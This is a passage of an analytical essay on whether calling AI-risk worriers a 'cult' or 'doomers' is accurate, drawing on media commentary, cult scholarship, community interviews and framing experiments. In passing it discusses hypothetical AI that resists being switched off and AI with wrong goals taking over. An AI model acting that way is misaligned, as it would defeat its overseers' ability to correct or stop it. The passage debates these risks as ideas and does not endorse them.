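Some critics see the companies' warnings as advertising rather than faith. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction really mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points to the contradiction between the companies' statements about catastrophe and how fast they release products. On the right, The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* describes it as suspicious that Coxon, a "random guy", appeared out of nowhere to ask for regulation.

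*Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel*, a post about the computer scientist Cal Newport, contains the sharpest form of the argument. A company that truly feared it was creating a catastrophe would stop, and would spend everything it had on forcing its rivals to stop too. The companies haven't stopped, so perhaps they aren't really afraid. They may want to look powerful before selling shares, or to attract engineers from a culture full of such fears.

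Coxon described a third possibility when he resigned, that a company may be afraid and still carry on because it doesn't trust its rivals. This reasoning is certainly convenient and could be self-deception, but the company isn't pretending to be afraid. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development. Sam Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Both men asked for part of what follows from the argument, though neither stopped building AI while he waited for an answer.

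The critics' explanation that warnings help companies recruit engineers works only if many good engineers already take the danger seriously. A cynical company could exploit that belief, but the engineers would still hold it sincerely.

Investors' behaviour doesn't settle whether the warnings are advertising. ABC News reports that shares slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, because slower construction of data centres would mean fewer sales of chips and building materials. An advertiser wouldn't want shares to fall, but about two months later Anthropic opened on the stock market at a value of more than $2 trillion, so the warnings can't have frightened investors much.

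Coxon expected the accusation and wrote in his first post, "This is not a marketing stunt". He added that executives softened their fears in public. In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, Rebecca Solnit (2026) observes that some people still called it a stunt, and she takes this as a sign of how little anyone trusts the industry. She doesn't trust it either, and her essay presents the dispute as one between "worshippers of machines" and human beings.

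Marketing is a poor explanation of what researchers in general believe, though it could explain what companies say. In AI Impacts' survey, academics were about as worried as researchers in industry, even though most academics have no AI product to sell.

### What the label did in the quarrel between Sacks and Anthropic

The marketing claim had already played a part in American policy a year before Coxon resigned. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying that AI was "more akin to something grown than something made", and that the people growing it didn't fully understand it. Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Sacks replied on X by accusing Clark of hiding a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules in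 their own favour.

Sacks was opposing a wave of state laws. Anthropic had supported one of them, California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. Sacks's general point was reasonable, because rules often cost a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. But SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it mostly spares start-ups, and supporting it would have been a poor way to crush them.

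Clark and Sacks also disagreed about a matter of fact. By Albergotti's account, Sacks saw gradual improvement and healthy competition, and thought that predictions of disaster and mass unemployment had failed. Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself, and that progress could then become much faster. They could have argued about how fast AI was improving and what would count as evidence, but the accusation turned the quarrel towards Clark's motives. Albergotti therefore had to consider whether Clark and Amodei were "faking it", and decided that they weren't.

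Benjamin Todd's review of forecasts suggests that events since then have favoured Clark's view of the speed of progress. That doesn't show he was right about losing control, but the speed of progress would have been more useful to argue about than his sincerity.

People who fear AI weren't all on Anthropic's side either, and two of them, Liron Shapira and Rob Miles, don't sound like part of a campaign to enrich the company. Albergotti quotes Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere and thought this made things worse. Shapira said that by building AI while talking about safety, Anthropic makes it seem all right for anybody to build it. Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied that Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem, but he also thought it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

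The administration's labels then changed. In November 2025, Sacks extended his accusation from one company to the whole "Doomer Industrial Complex". A few months later, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to d'Ancona, a senior Pentagon official wrote that Amodei "has a God-complex", and in April 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called him "an ideological lunatic". The administration had portrayed Anthropic's leaders in October as cunning businessmen who only pretended to be afraid, but by April it was portraying Amodei as a fanatic. These descriptions are nearly opposite, but both supported the conclusion that nobody in government needed to take the company's advice.

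It's hard to show that the labels changed any policy. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, months before Sacks attacked Clark, so Sacks was defending a position the administration already held. His accusation didn't prevent all regulation, since Trump issued a fuller order of his own in June 2026. The insults didn't obviously hurt Anthropic with its customers either. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, reached the top of the app rankings after the company's row with the Pentagon, though many of the new users may have been protesting against OpenAI, which had taken over the military work.

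### Labels with an argument and labels without one

Insulting people by calling them a cult doesn't weaken an argument that would work without the insult. One way to judge these texts is therefore to ignore the label and see what reasons they give for thinking that AI won't cause a catastrophe.

| Speaker | Label | Target | Reason given for doubting the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | "a conspiracy theory about math and code" | People who fear AI | Machines have no evolved drive to survive |
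| LeCun | "apocalyptic cult" | People who fear AI | Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate |
| Trump | "hoax" | People who fear AI, and executives who want rules | A strong president is enough |
| Lennard | "millenarian narratives" | Technology executives | None, because her argument is about distraction |
| Marshall | "top-line weirdos" | Leading rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists | None, and he accepts that the danger may be real |
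| d’Ancona | "cult of Anthropic" | Anthropic | None, because he shares the fear |

Only Andreessen and LeCun combine the label with a reason that bears on how AI would behave. Lennard, Marshall and d'Ancona don't need one, since none of them is trying to show that AI is safe. Trump's posts are the clearest case of using the label instead of answering the argument that AI is dangerous. Readers can also mistake the other texts for answers to that argument if they remember the word "cult" and forget what the writer used it for.

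In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, Newport says that Altman, Amodei and many of their employees seem to see themselves as "prophets" of a digital god. He also objects on technical grounds that agents based on language models are too limited and uneven to become superintelligent by themselves. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he adds that the companies avoid this problem by claiming that AI will design its own better successors, an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* took that idea seriously, and its age doesn't count against it. Still, evidence could show whether Newport is right about language models, but not whether somebody is a prophet.

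Some critics don't use the cult label, so a researcher who fears existential risk can reply to them without first having to prove that she isn't in a cult. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a rogue AI would run into many physical limits, and that researchers would have several chances to stop it. Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines how automated systems affect people. They say they take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to be about who is responsible for AI now.

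People who fear AI and people who criticise the industry for other reasons also have names for their opponents. "Accelerationist" means someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. It isn't always an insult, since some call themselves "effective accelerationists", and Basu uses it as a plain description of Trump. Accelerationists call the other side "decels", short for decelerationists. Disconnect's *The Religion of Techno-Optimism* applies the religious charge to techno-optimists instead, describing Andreessen as demanding a faith that nobody may question.

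The name-calling became more serious in the spring of 2026, after an attack on Altman. According to Religion News Service, the accused man had described himself as an "AI safetyist" and had named Yudkowsky as an influence. Most safety advocates condemned the attack. Yudkowsky also put some of the blame on accelerationists, and accelerationists blamed doomers like him. Andreessen had claimed three years earlier that the movement was "already calling for physical violence", and its opponents could now cite the attack. One man's alleged actions are weak evidence about a movement whose best-known members denounced the attack.

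People who are neither doomers nor accelerationists get abuse as well. In *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026) says that Gebru, Bender and other scientists, many of them women, face growing online attacks on their work and characters from people excited about AGI. He notes that these critics are loosely labelled "anti AI", and says the attackers are an "army of sock puppets", partly organised by companies. Readers can find the insults on the scientists' public accounts, but can't tell from them who paid for them. The $1 billion plot that Sacks alleges is hard to verify for the same reason.

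## Whether "cult" is an accurate description

Scholars who study groups that others call cults mostly avoid the word. The sociologist Eileen Barker gives the main reason in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* (2014). In everyday speech, "cult" suggests a group that brainwashes recruits, runs financial rackets, abuses children and may end in mass suicide. Defining the word this way prevents scholars from investigating whether a particular group does these things, because calling it a cult already assumes that it does. Since the 1970s, scholars have tended to say "new religious movement" instead, which Barker defines as a religion whose members are mostly converts.

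"Cult" used to be a neutral technical term. The sociologist Colin Campbell writes that careless use by the media and by opponents of particular groups has made it increasingly hard for social scientists to use. In *The C word*, Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) say that scholars don't agree on what it means. They recommend asking what the speaker has in mind, which might be odd beliefs, a dishonest leader or abuse. They make an exception for survivors of abuse, if the word helps them describe what happened and heal. Inform, a British charity that provides information about minority religions, explains in *When is a Group a Cult?* why it prefers to report specific facts. It would rather tell people that a group's founder "has been convicted of murder" than that the group is an evil cult.

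### What to look for

Other researchers think the behaviour behind the word is definite enough to study. The best-known criteria come from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied how Chinese communists pressed people to change their beliefs in the 1950s and later applied his findings to religious groups. He described eight marks of what he called thought reform:

- control over what members hear and say
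- experiences that leaders have staged but that seem spontaneous
- a demand for moral purity
- constant confession
- a doctrine with the supposed certainty of science
- jargon that reduces hard questions to slogans
- a rule that doctrine overrides a member's own experience
- a belief that outsiders don't deserve to exist, usually in a metaphorical sense

*How Cults Manipulate a Person's Thinking and Behavior*, on the sociologist Janja Lalich's website, says that the more of these marks a group has, the more control it has over its members. It also quotes Lifton's view that "even a scientific organization" can become a cult, so working on a technical subject doesn't exempt AI researchers. Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update on Cults* (1996) describes statistical attempts to measure such groups, which found four main dimensions: compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency.

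Massimo Introvigne argues in *Brainwashing* that theories of mind control are circular. He says their supporters claim to know that a group brainwashes its members because nobody would otherwise believe anything so strange. Introvigne has long been a party to this dispute, and anti-cult activists accuse scholars like him of being apologists. He doesn't deny that some groups are dangerous, and he uses the term "criminal religious movements" for those that commit real crimes such as violence or sexual abuse.

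His objection is a good reason to leave the strangeness of a belief out of the test. A fair list should contain only things that an outsider could check:

| Question | What would count as a yes |
|---|---|
| Is the leader beyond criticism? | Members never contradict the leader in public, or suffer if they do |
| Does the group control members' lives? | It decides where they live, whom they see or what they do with their money |
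| Does it punish people for leaving? | Former members lose friends, family, money or the freedom to speak |
| Is its doctrine closed? | Members may not question the central belief, and no evidence could change it |
| Does it isolate members? | They depend on the group for their work, friends and information |

Simply calling a movement a cult is not very informative. *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?*, from Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple, favors the term "cult-like behavior" and also applies it to college fraternities, megachurches and sales teams. Barker adds that people often confuse a movement with its leaders or its ordinary members, so it matters whose behaviour is being described.

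### The Zizians

The label "cult" best fits the Zizians, whom authorities describe as followers of Jack LaSota, known as "Ziz". Duncan calls them a splinter sect of the rationalists that "fled to tugboats". The Associated Press' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes them as a "cultlike group" of young, highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI, and links them to six deaths.

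Courthouse News describes the case in California. In 2022, three members faced eviction from a lot in Vallejo where they lived in converted box trucks. Prosecutors say they attacked the landlord, Curtis Lind, who survived a shattered skull and a samurai sword through his torso. Lind shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian, so at least one of the six dead was a member of the group. Lind was due to testify against the other two when he was killed in January 2025. Prosecutors have charged another member, Maximilian Snyder, with his murder.

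Days after Lind's death, a US Border Patrol agent died in a shooting in Vermont involving two people from the group. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven members faced charges in three states. A Pennsylvania prosecutor later charged one of them, Michelle Zajko, with murdering her parents, according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*.

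LaSota rejects the name "Zizian", according to Newsday. By January 2026, LaSota faced charges over weapons, drugs, trespassing and obstructing the investigation into the deaths of Zajko's parents, but charges aren't convictions. When Courthouse News wrote about the California case in 2025, nobody had charged LaSota with a killing.

Members of this group lived together, cut off from the wider community, around one dominant figure. That fits part of the list, though the public record contains far more about the alleged crimes than about whether members could disagree or leave. The case's implications for other rationalists are harder to judge. According to Lalich's website, Lifton's formula for an extreme group is an immoderate personality combined with an immoderate ideology, and a belief that the world may soon end could easily be such an ideology. But millions of people have expected the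 world to end soon and attacked no one. Barker also points out that the media prefer shocking stories, so the public hears far more about a violent splinter group than about people who only attend a reading group.

### The rationalist community

The rationalists do have something like a religion. Duncan describes the community's winter festival, Secular Solstice, which drew nearly 500 people in Berkeley in December 2025. A 28-person choir sang, and the chandeliers went out one by one. At the darkest moment the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold helps to run LessWrong and has called himself a kind of "village priest".

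Barker uses a broad definition, under which a religion is anything that offers answers to questions of ultimate concern, such as what happens at death. Secular Solstice arguably qualifies, but so would many harmless gatherings, and none of the five questions on the list is about ceremonial features such as candles or choirs.

Better evidence comes from people inside the AI safety community. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024 what mistakes their movement had made, and eight said it was too insular. Two of them complained that it publishes too much on LessWrong and a sister forum instead of in academic journals, and so gets less peer review. Two others thought jargon like "p(doom)" put outsiders off. Holly Elmore suspected the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things their way.

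Four of the 17 thought that people in the movement don't think for themselves enough. Alex Turner complained of "hero worship" of a few thinkers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ajeya Cotra thought that Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had been too secretive about its research. MIRI feared that publishing would help companies build more powerful AI. A biologist who works on dangerous viruses might give a similar reason for secrecy, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.

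The same interviews are evidence that Yudkowsky isn't beyond criticism. Nine people objected to relying too heavily on abstract arguments such as his, and some thought he was too confident of disaster. Many gave their criticisms under their own names. However, nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the interviews don't include the people who work most closely with him.

Duncan also reports that former participants describe some of the community's psychological workshops as coercive. Outside the Zizians, this is the most serious complaint about control over members' lives. But it concerns particular workshops, and a person can read LessWrong for years without attending one. Parts of the community therefore come close to meeting the criterion for isolation, and a few may come close to meeting the one for control, but the forum itself is open to any critic.

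### Effective altruism

The label "cult" fits effective altruism less well. The movement has prominent thinkers but no single leader, and its largest funder gives billions to global health as well as AI safety, which would be odd if members had to hold one belief about AI.

The most plausible worry is that people depend on the AI safety network. Richard Ngo, another of the 17 experts, called AI safety too "structurally power-seeking". His examples included raising large sums, recruiting high school students, and favouring people who are worried about AI for jobs and grants. EA donors fund much of the work on AI safety. Someone whose salary, friends and next job all depend on the same network has a reason to keep quiet about doubts, even if nobody asked them to.

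Moving around within the network seems easy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving EA's main funder for an AI company, and what he thought about people worried about AI risk working at such companies. He showed the post to both organisations' communications staff first but said he was speaking only for himself. Leaving the network may be harder, as it would be for an academic who left a small discipline after twenty years. That creates real pressure to conform, but the loss is much less severe than losing one's family.

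Members also criticise the movement's ideas harshly. Elmore told her interviewer that longtermism "was developed basically so that AI safety could be the most important cause". She may be wrong about the history, but members of a group with a closed doctrine don't usually accuse its founders of devising a theory to justify a conclusion they had already reached.

### The frontier labs

Most of the evidence about the labs concerns Anthropic. Manthorpe's *Notes on Anthropic* found that the company had an unusually strong culture, even for a technology company. The most useful account is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) by Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about two years later. The letter describes how a company of sincere people can talk itself into things.

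The reasoning starts with the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. If so, keeping it ahead is altruistic, which makes it easier to compromise on safety to stay ahead. But this holds only if the rivals are untrustworthy, so employees have a reason to think badly of them, since "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". Zarkesh didn't fully notice this motivated reasoning until after leaving, and says few people leave.

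This resembles the sharp division between good and bad people, or between "them and us", that Barker often finds in new religious movements. Political parties can divide people this way too. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic for delaying its next big training run and for letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which an isolated group would be unlikely to do.

Of the criteria on the list, the labs come closest to meeting the one on penalties for leaving. *Big Picture AI Safety* notes that contracts limit what researchers can say about their former employers, in some cases for life. Leaving can also cost employees money. Duncan writes that Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested. Many ordinary companies use shares to keep their staff, but a lifelong restriction on speech is harder to defend at a company whose product might endanger everyone.

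Even so, Coxon and Zarkesh both left and criticised the company in public. Rather than shun Coxon, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed.

Not all of Anthropic's staff seem to be believers, either. The jokingly titled *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei worried that new hires weren't there for the mission. He would have less reason to worry if he had a cult leader's control over recruits.

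### How members argue with one another

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Nate Soares of MIRI called the company's communications "slimy" in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Anthropic's leaders say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares wasn't sure whether that could justify building superintelligence, but he was sure that anyone who takes on the task must do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to do it. He complained that Amodei changed the subject when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans.

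Ten days later, CA23 (2026) posted another long critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, on the same forum. CA23 argues that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and plans to use its lead for safety research before gambling on a decisive final step. CA23 thinks this strategy is deeply flawed, but first sets out six arguments in its favour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is milder, and calls the company "frustrating" because it takes bold stands and then disappoints.

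These quarrels are evidence against the idea of a single obedient group, but weaker evidence than they might seem, because religious sects also quarrel, often over the finer points of a doctrine they all accept. Soares and Amodei disagree about what a responsible person should do about superintelligence, but both think it could be catastrophic. The 17 experts disagreed more widely. Seven accepted some version of the story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Five thought the existence of the leading AI companies was probably bad, and Adam Gleave thought the safety community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". But the interviewer chose people who were at least partly convinced that AI is an existential risk, so the interviews can't show how the community treats someone who isn't.

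A better test is whether believers can say what would change their minds. The worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study could. Another test is how believers respond if the predicted catastrophe doesn't happen. According to Barker, when a predicted end doesn't come, some religious movements recalculate the date and others say the event took place in the spirit world. Coxon said that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, so survival until 2031 wouldn't prove him wrong. But it should make people who gave that outcome a high probability less confident in their reasoning. If they move the date and keep the same confidence, the comparison with a closed doctrine will look much stronger.

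### Researchers in general

The cult label does not fit worried AI researchers as a whole. The conference authors in AI Impacts' survey work in many countries for thousands of employers and supervisors, and most have never met. They have no common leader, no membership to give up and nobody to punish them for changing their minds.

### Whether a cult could be right

A group can resemble a cult and still make true claims. Ancient writers describe the followers of Pythagoras as a secretive brotherhood who avoided eating beans and settled arguments by citing what their master had said. By that account, the group would do badly on the five questions, but the Pythagorean theorem is true and anyone can check the proof.

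Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The origin of an idea can explain why people believe it, but doesn't determine whether it's true. The argument that an AI might resist being switched off has the same strengths and weaknesses whether it comes from Yudkowsky or anyone else.

In this dispute, the fallacy can also combine with the circular reasoning that Introvigne describes. A critic whose only evidence is that extinction by machine sounds bizarre decides that people who believe in it must be in a cult, and then dismisses the belief because it comes from a cult.

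Where an argument comes from does matter when people can't check it and have to take someone's word for it. A patient who can't read a scan is right to ask whether the doctor owns shares in the company that sells the treatment. Much of the public debate about AI depends on the same kind of trust. Few people can assess Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, and nobody outside Anthropic can see what its staff have seen in unreleased models.

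Probability theory shows how much a source's reliability should matter. Write the chance of danger as odds, so that 5% becomes 1 to 19. After hearing a warning, a listener should multiply the odds by

P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it isn't)

Suppose an independent expert would warn of a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so a listener who thought the danger 5% likely should raise that estimate to about 17%. If the warning instead comes from a member of a closed group, who would give it 99% of the time if the danger were real and 95% of the time if it weren't, it is almost as likely either way, and the listener should raise the estimate only to 5.2%.

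So if the worried researchers were a cult, their warnings would be almost no evidence of danger, but they wouldn't be evidence that AI is safe either. The listener who started at 5% should stay at about 5%, and would need some other reason to go lower.

The direction of a group's bias also matters. A forum where people gain respect by spotting new dangers may produce too many warnings. The motivated reasoning that Zarkesh describes pushes Anthropic's staff the other way on one important point, because they need to believe that building advanced AI is acceptable if the right people do it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet to align superintelligence made his own work harder to justify, so it deserves more weight than his 10% estimate, which may partly reflect years among people who already shared his fears.

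Members of the community face the same problem as outsiders. Ole Jorgensen, one of the 17 experts, thought that many of his colleagues defer to others "when they don't even realize they're deferring". A researcher can ignore whether her friends are in a cult if she has checked the argument herself, but if she believes it mainly because they do, she has as much reason as any critic to ask how they came to believe it.

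## What experiments and polls show about the effect on the public

Researchers have directly tested, in experiments, the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether hearing "cult" or "doomer" makes people discount warnings about AI, though a listener who thinks a warning comes from a closed group has good reason to discount it.

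### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk distracts people from AI's present risks. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

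Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same for every group. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes are within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

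If the critics are right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than people who have read nothing. The table shows the main effects of the extinction headlines. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

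| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
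| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about existential risk. Most ratings for immediate harms also went up, though only the increase in the first study was clearly more than chance.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which the critics would predict and whose p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third study didn't reproduce the drop. Its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 among its participants is unlikely. But the third study wasn't an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and asked everyone to rate all the statements instead of one of each kind.

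In the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They also rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. They are unlikely to have thought a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than biased software, so the ratings are probably a rough measure of concern. Sympathy with people who fear existential risk doesn't seem to explain the result, since Hoes called that fear "sci-fi doom" in a post quoted in *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*.

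The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about present harms, at least for the few minutes a survey takes. But critics are often more concerned with newspapers, governments and research funders. A participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a front page has limited space and a research budget has limited money. The control group read nothing, so the comparison shows what happens when people read an extra story about extinction, not what happens when an editor prints that story instead of one about biased hiring software. Finding that out would require tracking news coverage and grants over several years. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

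Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to act on AI, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction messages haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, a headline could make people more worried about extinction without making them more likely to call a politician.

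### An hour with a worried speaker

The audience at Harvard in March 2026, whose high estimates of the risk came up earlier, heard about an hour of argument, much more than five headlines can convey. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

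*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who took the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of them didn't change their answer. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this makes the change look larger than it was because people could only choose from seven ranges.

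People who knew least about the subject changed their minds most:

| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This fits the earlier finding that eight weeks of debate barely changed the views of forecasters who could already summarise both sides. But the ten experts were self-described, and only two of them changed their answers, so we can't conclude from their answers that expertise makes people less worried.

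There are several reasons not to expect the same effect on the general public. People chose to attend an evening about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of the 89 people compared already agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023. In a national poll two months after the statement appeared, 70% of American voters agreed with it, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. About 180 people came, so the comparison leaves out half of them. Forty answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed.

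The study had no control group, and people who had just spent an hour listening to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree. Soares also co-wrote the study, and so helped measure the talk's success. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, when the effect might have worn off.

### Whether a dismissive label makes people disbelieve a warning

By early 2025, Field was describing the online debate as increasingly tribal, with name-calling such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". The experiments that come closest to testing the effect of such names studied the phrase "conspiracy theory", which Marc Andreessen used in 2023 to describe the fear of AI.

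Wood, in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, expected the label "conspiracy theory" to make claims less believable but found no evidence that it did. In the first of two experiments, 150 Americans rated the likelihood of various claims about secret plots, labelled either "conspiracy theories" or "ideas". The speculative claims averaged 2.46 out of 5 under both labels. In the second, 802 Americans read an invented news story about Canadian politicians misusing public money. Belief averaged 4.81 out of 7 with "Conspiracy Theories" in the headline and 4.89 with "Corruption Allegations". That difference could easily have arisen by chance, though the experiment had an 80% probability of detecting even a small effect.

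Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated the first experiment with 170 people and again found that the label had almost no effect. Of the people who had read about "ideas", 42 later remembered the word as "conspiracy theories", while only one person made the opposite mistake. Many readers seem to supply the label themselves, but that can't fully explain the result, because the label also made no difference among people who remembered the word correctly.

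In three more studies, Douglas and her colleagues found that people preferred to use the label for claims they already found hard to believe. Similarly, most people who call the worried AI researchers a cult may have already rejected their warning.

Dentith, Husting and Orr (2023), in *Does the Phrase “Conspiracy Theory” Matter?*, think it's too early to call the phrase harmless. They asked 1,000 Americans whether anyone besides Lee Harvey Oswald was involved in killing President Kennedy. Without any label, 48% strongly supported the idea. Strong support was 51% when the idea was described as a justified "conspiracy theory", but fell to 30% when it was described as an "unjustified belief" and "just another conspiracy theory".

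The fall is large, but the label may not have caused it. The last version also called the belief unjustified and reversed the question, so people had to disagree with the statement to support the theory. Survey respondents often lean towards agreeing with whatever they read. Average agreement with the three statements as written was 6.3, 6.2 and 5.2 out of 10, so people leaned towards agreeing with all three, even though the third contradicted the first two.

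### Insults and accusations

The labels "doomer" and "cult" describe people, whereas "conspiracy theory" describes a claim. Wood suggested that the "conspiracy theory" label might damage a theorist's reputation even if it didn't make the theory less believable. Such damage could matter more for AI, where most people have to rely on trust.

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested attacks on scientists. They gave 439 college students unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Half the claims came with a criticism of the scientist or the research. The table shows how far each kind of criticism moved students' attitudes to the claim on a six-point scale:

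| What students read | Change in support |
|---|---|
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | −0.70 |
| The research had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 |
| A company that benefits had paid the scientist | −0.59 |
| Other researchers think the scientist is sloppy | −0.15 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 |

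A conflict of interest hurt a claim about as much as a flaw in the research. The last two criticisms, which were about competence, had no statistically clear effect. If the public treats AI researchers the same way, David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic spreads fear to capture regulators could do more damage than calling its staff a cult. But "sloppy" is much milder than "cult", and the students had never heard of these scientists.

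In *‘Cult’ rhetoric in the twenty-first century*, Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) surveyed more than 2,000 people and found that they generally saw the word "cult" negatively but were more likely to see "new religious movement" as neutral. In an experiment reported in *The Psychological Framing of Cults*, Pfeifer (1992) gave people a story about a young man who joins a group and goes through its indoctrination, changing only whether the group was the Moonies, the Marines or the Catholic Church. The group's name significantly affected how people rated him and the group's methods. But Pfeifer asked people to judge a group's behaviour, and they might think badly of a group while still believing its warning about a danger.

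In an experiment with 813 Hungarians, arguments ridiculing people who hold conspiracy beliefs reduced those beliefs, as did rational counterarguments (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016, *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*). A mocking article about AI doomers might therefore reduce concern about AI risk where the word "doomer" alone would not.

Labels could also silence people without changing their minds. Douglas and her colleagues describe French experiments in which people who had to defend conspiracy theories were more afraid of social exclusion than people who had to criticise them. The PhD student who said that talking about self-improving AI at a university risked ridicule described a similar fear. Anonymous surveys like Wood's would miss this effect, because respondents don't risk ridicule for their answers.

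A simple experiment could directly test how these labels affect people's responses to warnings about AI. Participants would all read the same warning, with its author described at random as a researcher, a "doomer" or a member of a "cult". They would then say how likely they think the danger is, whether they trust the author, and whether they would repeat the warning to a friend.

### American opinion in the autumn of 2026

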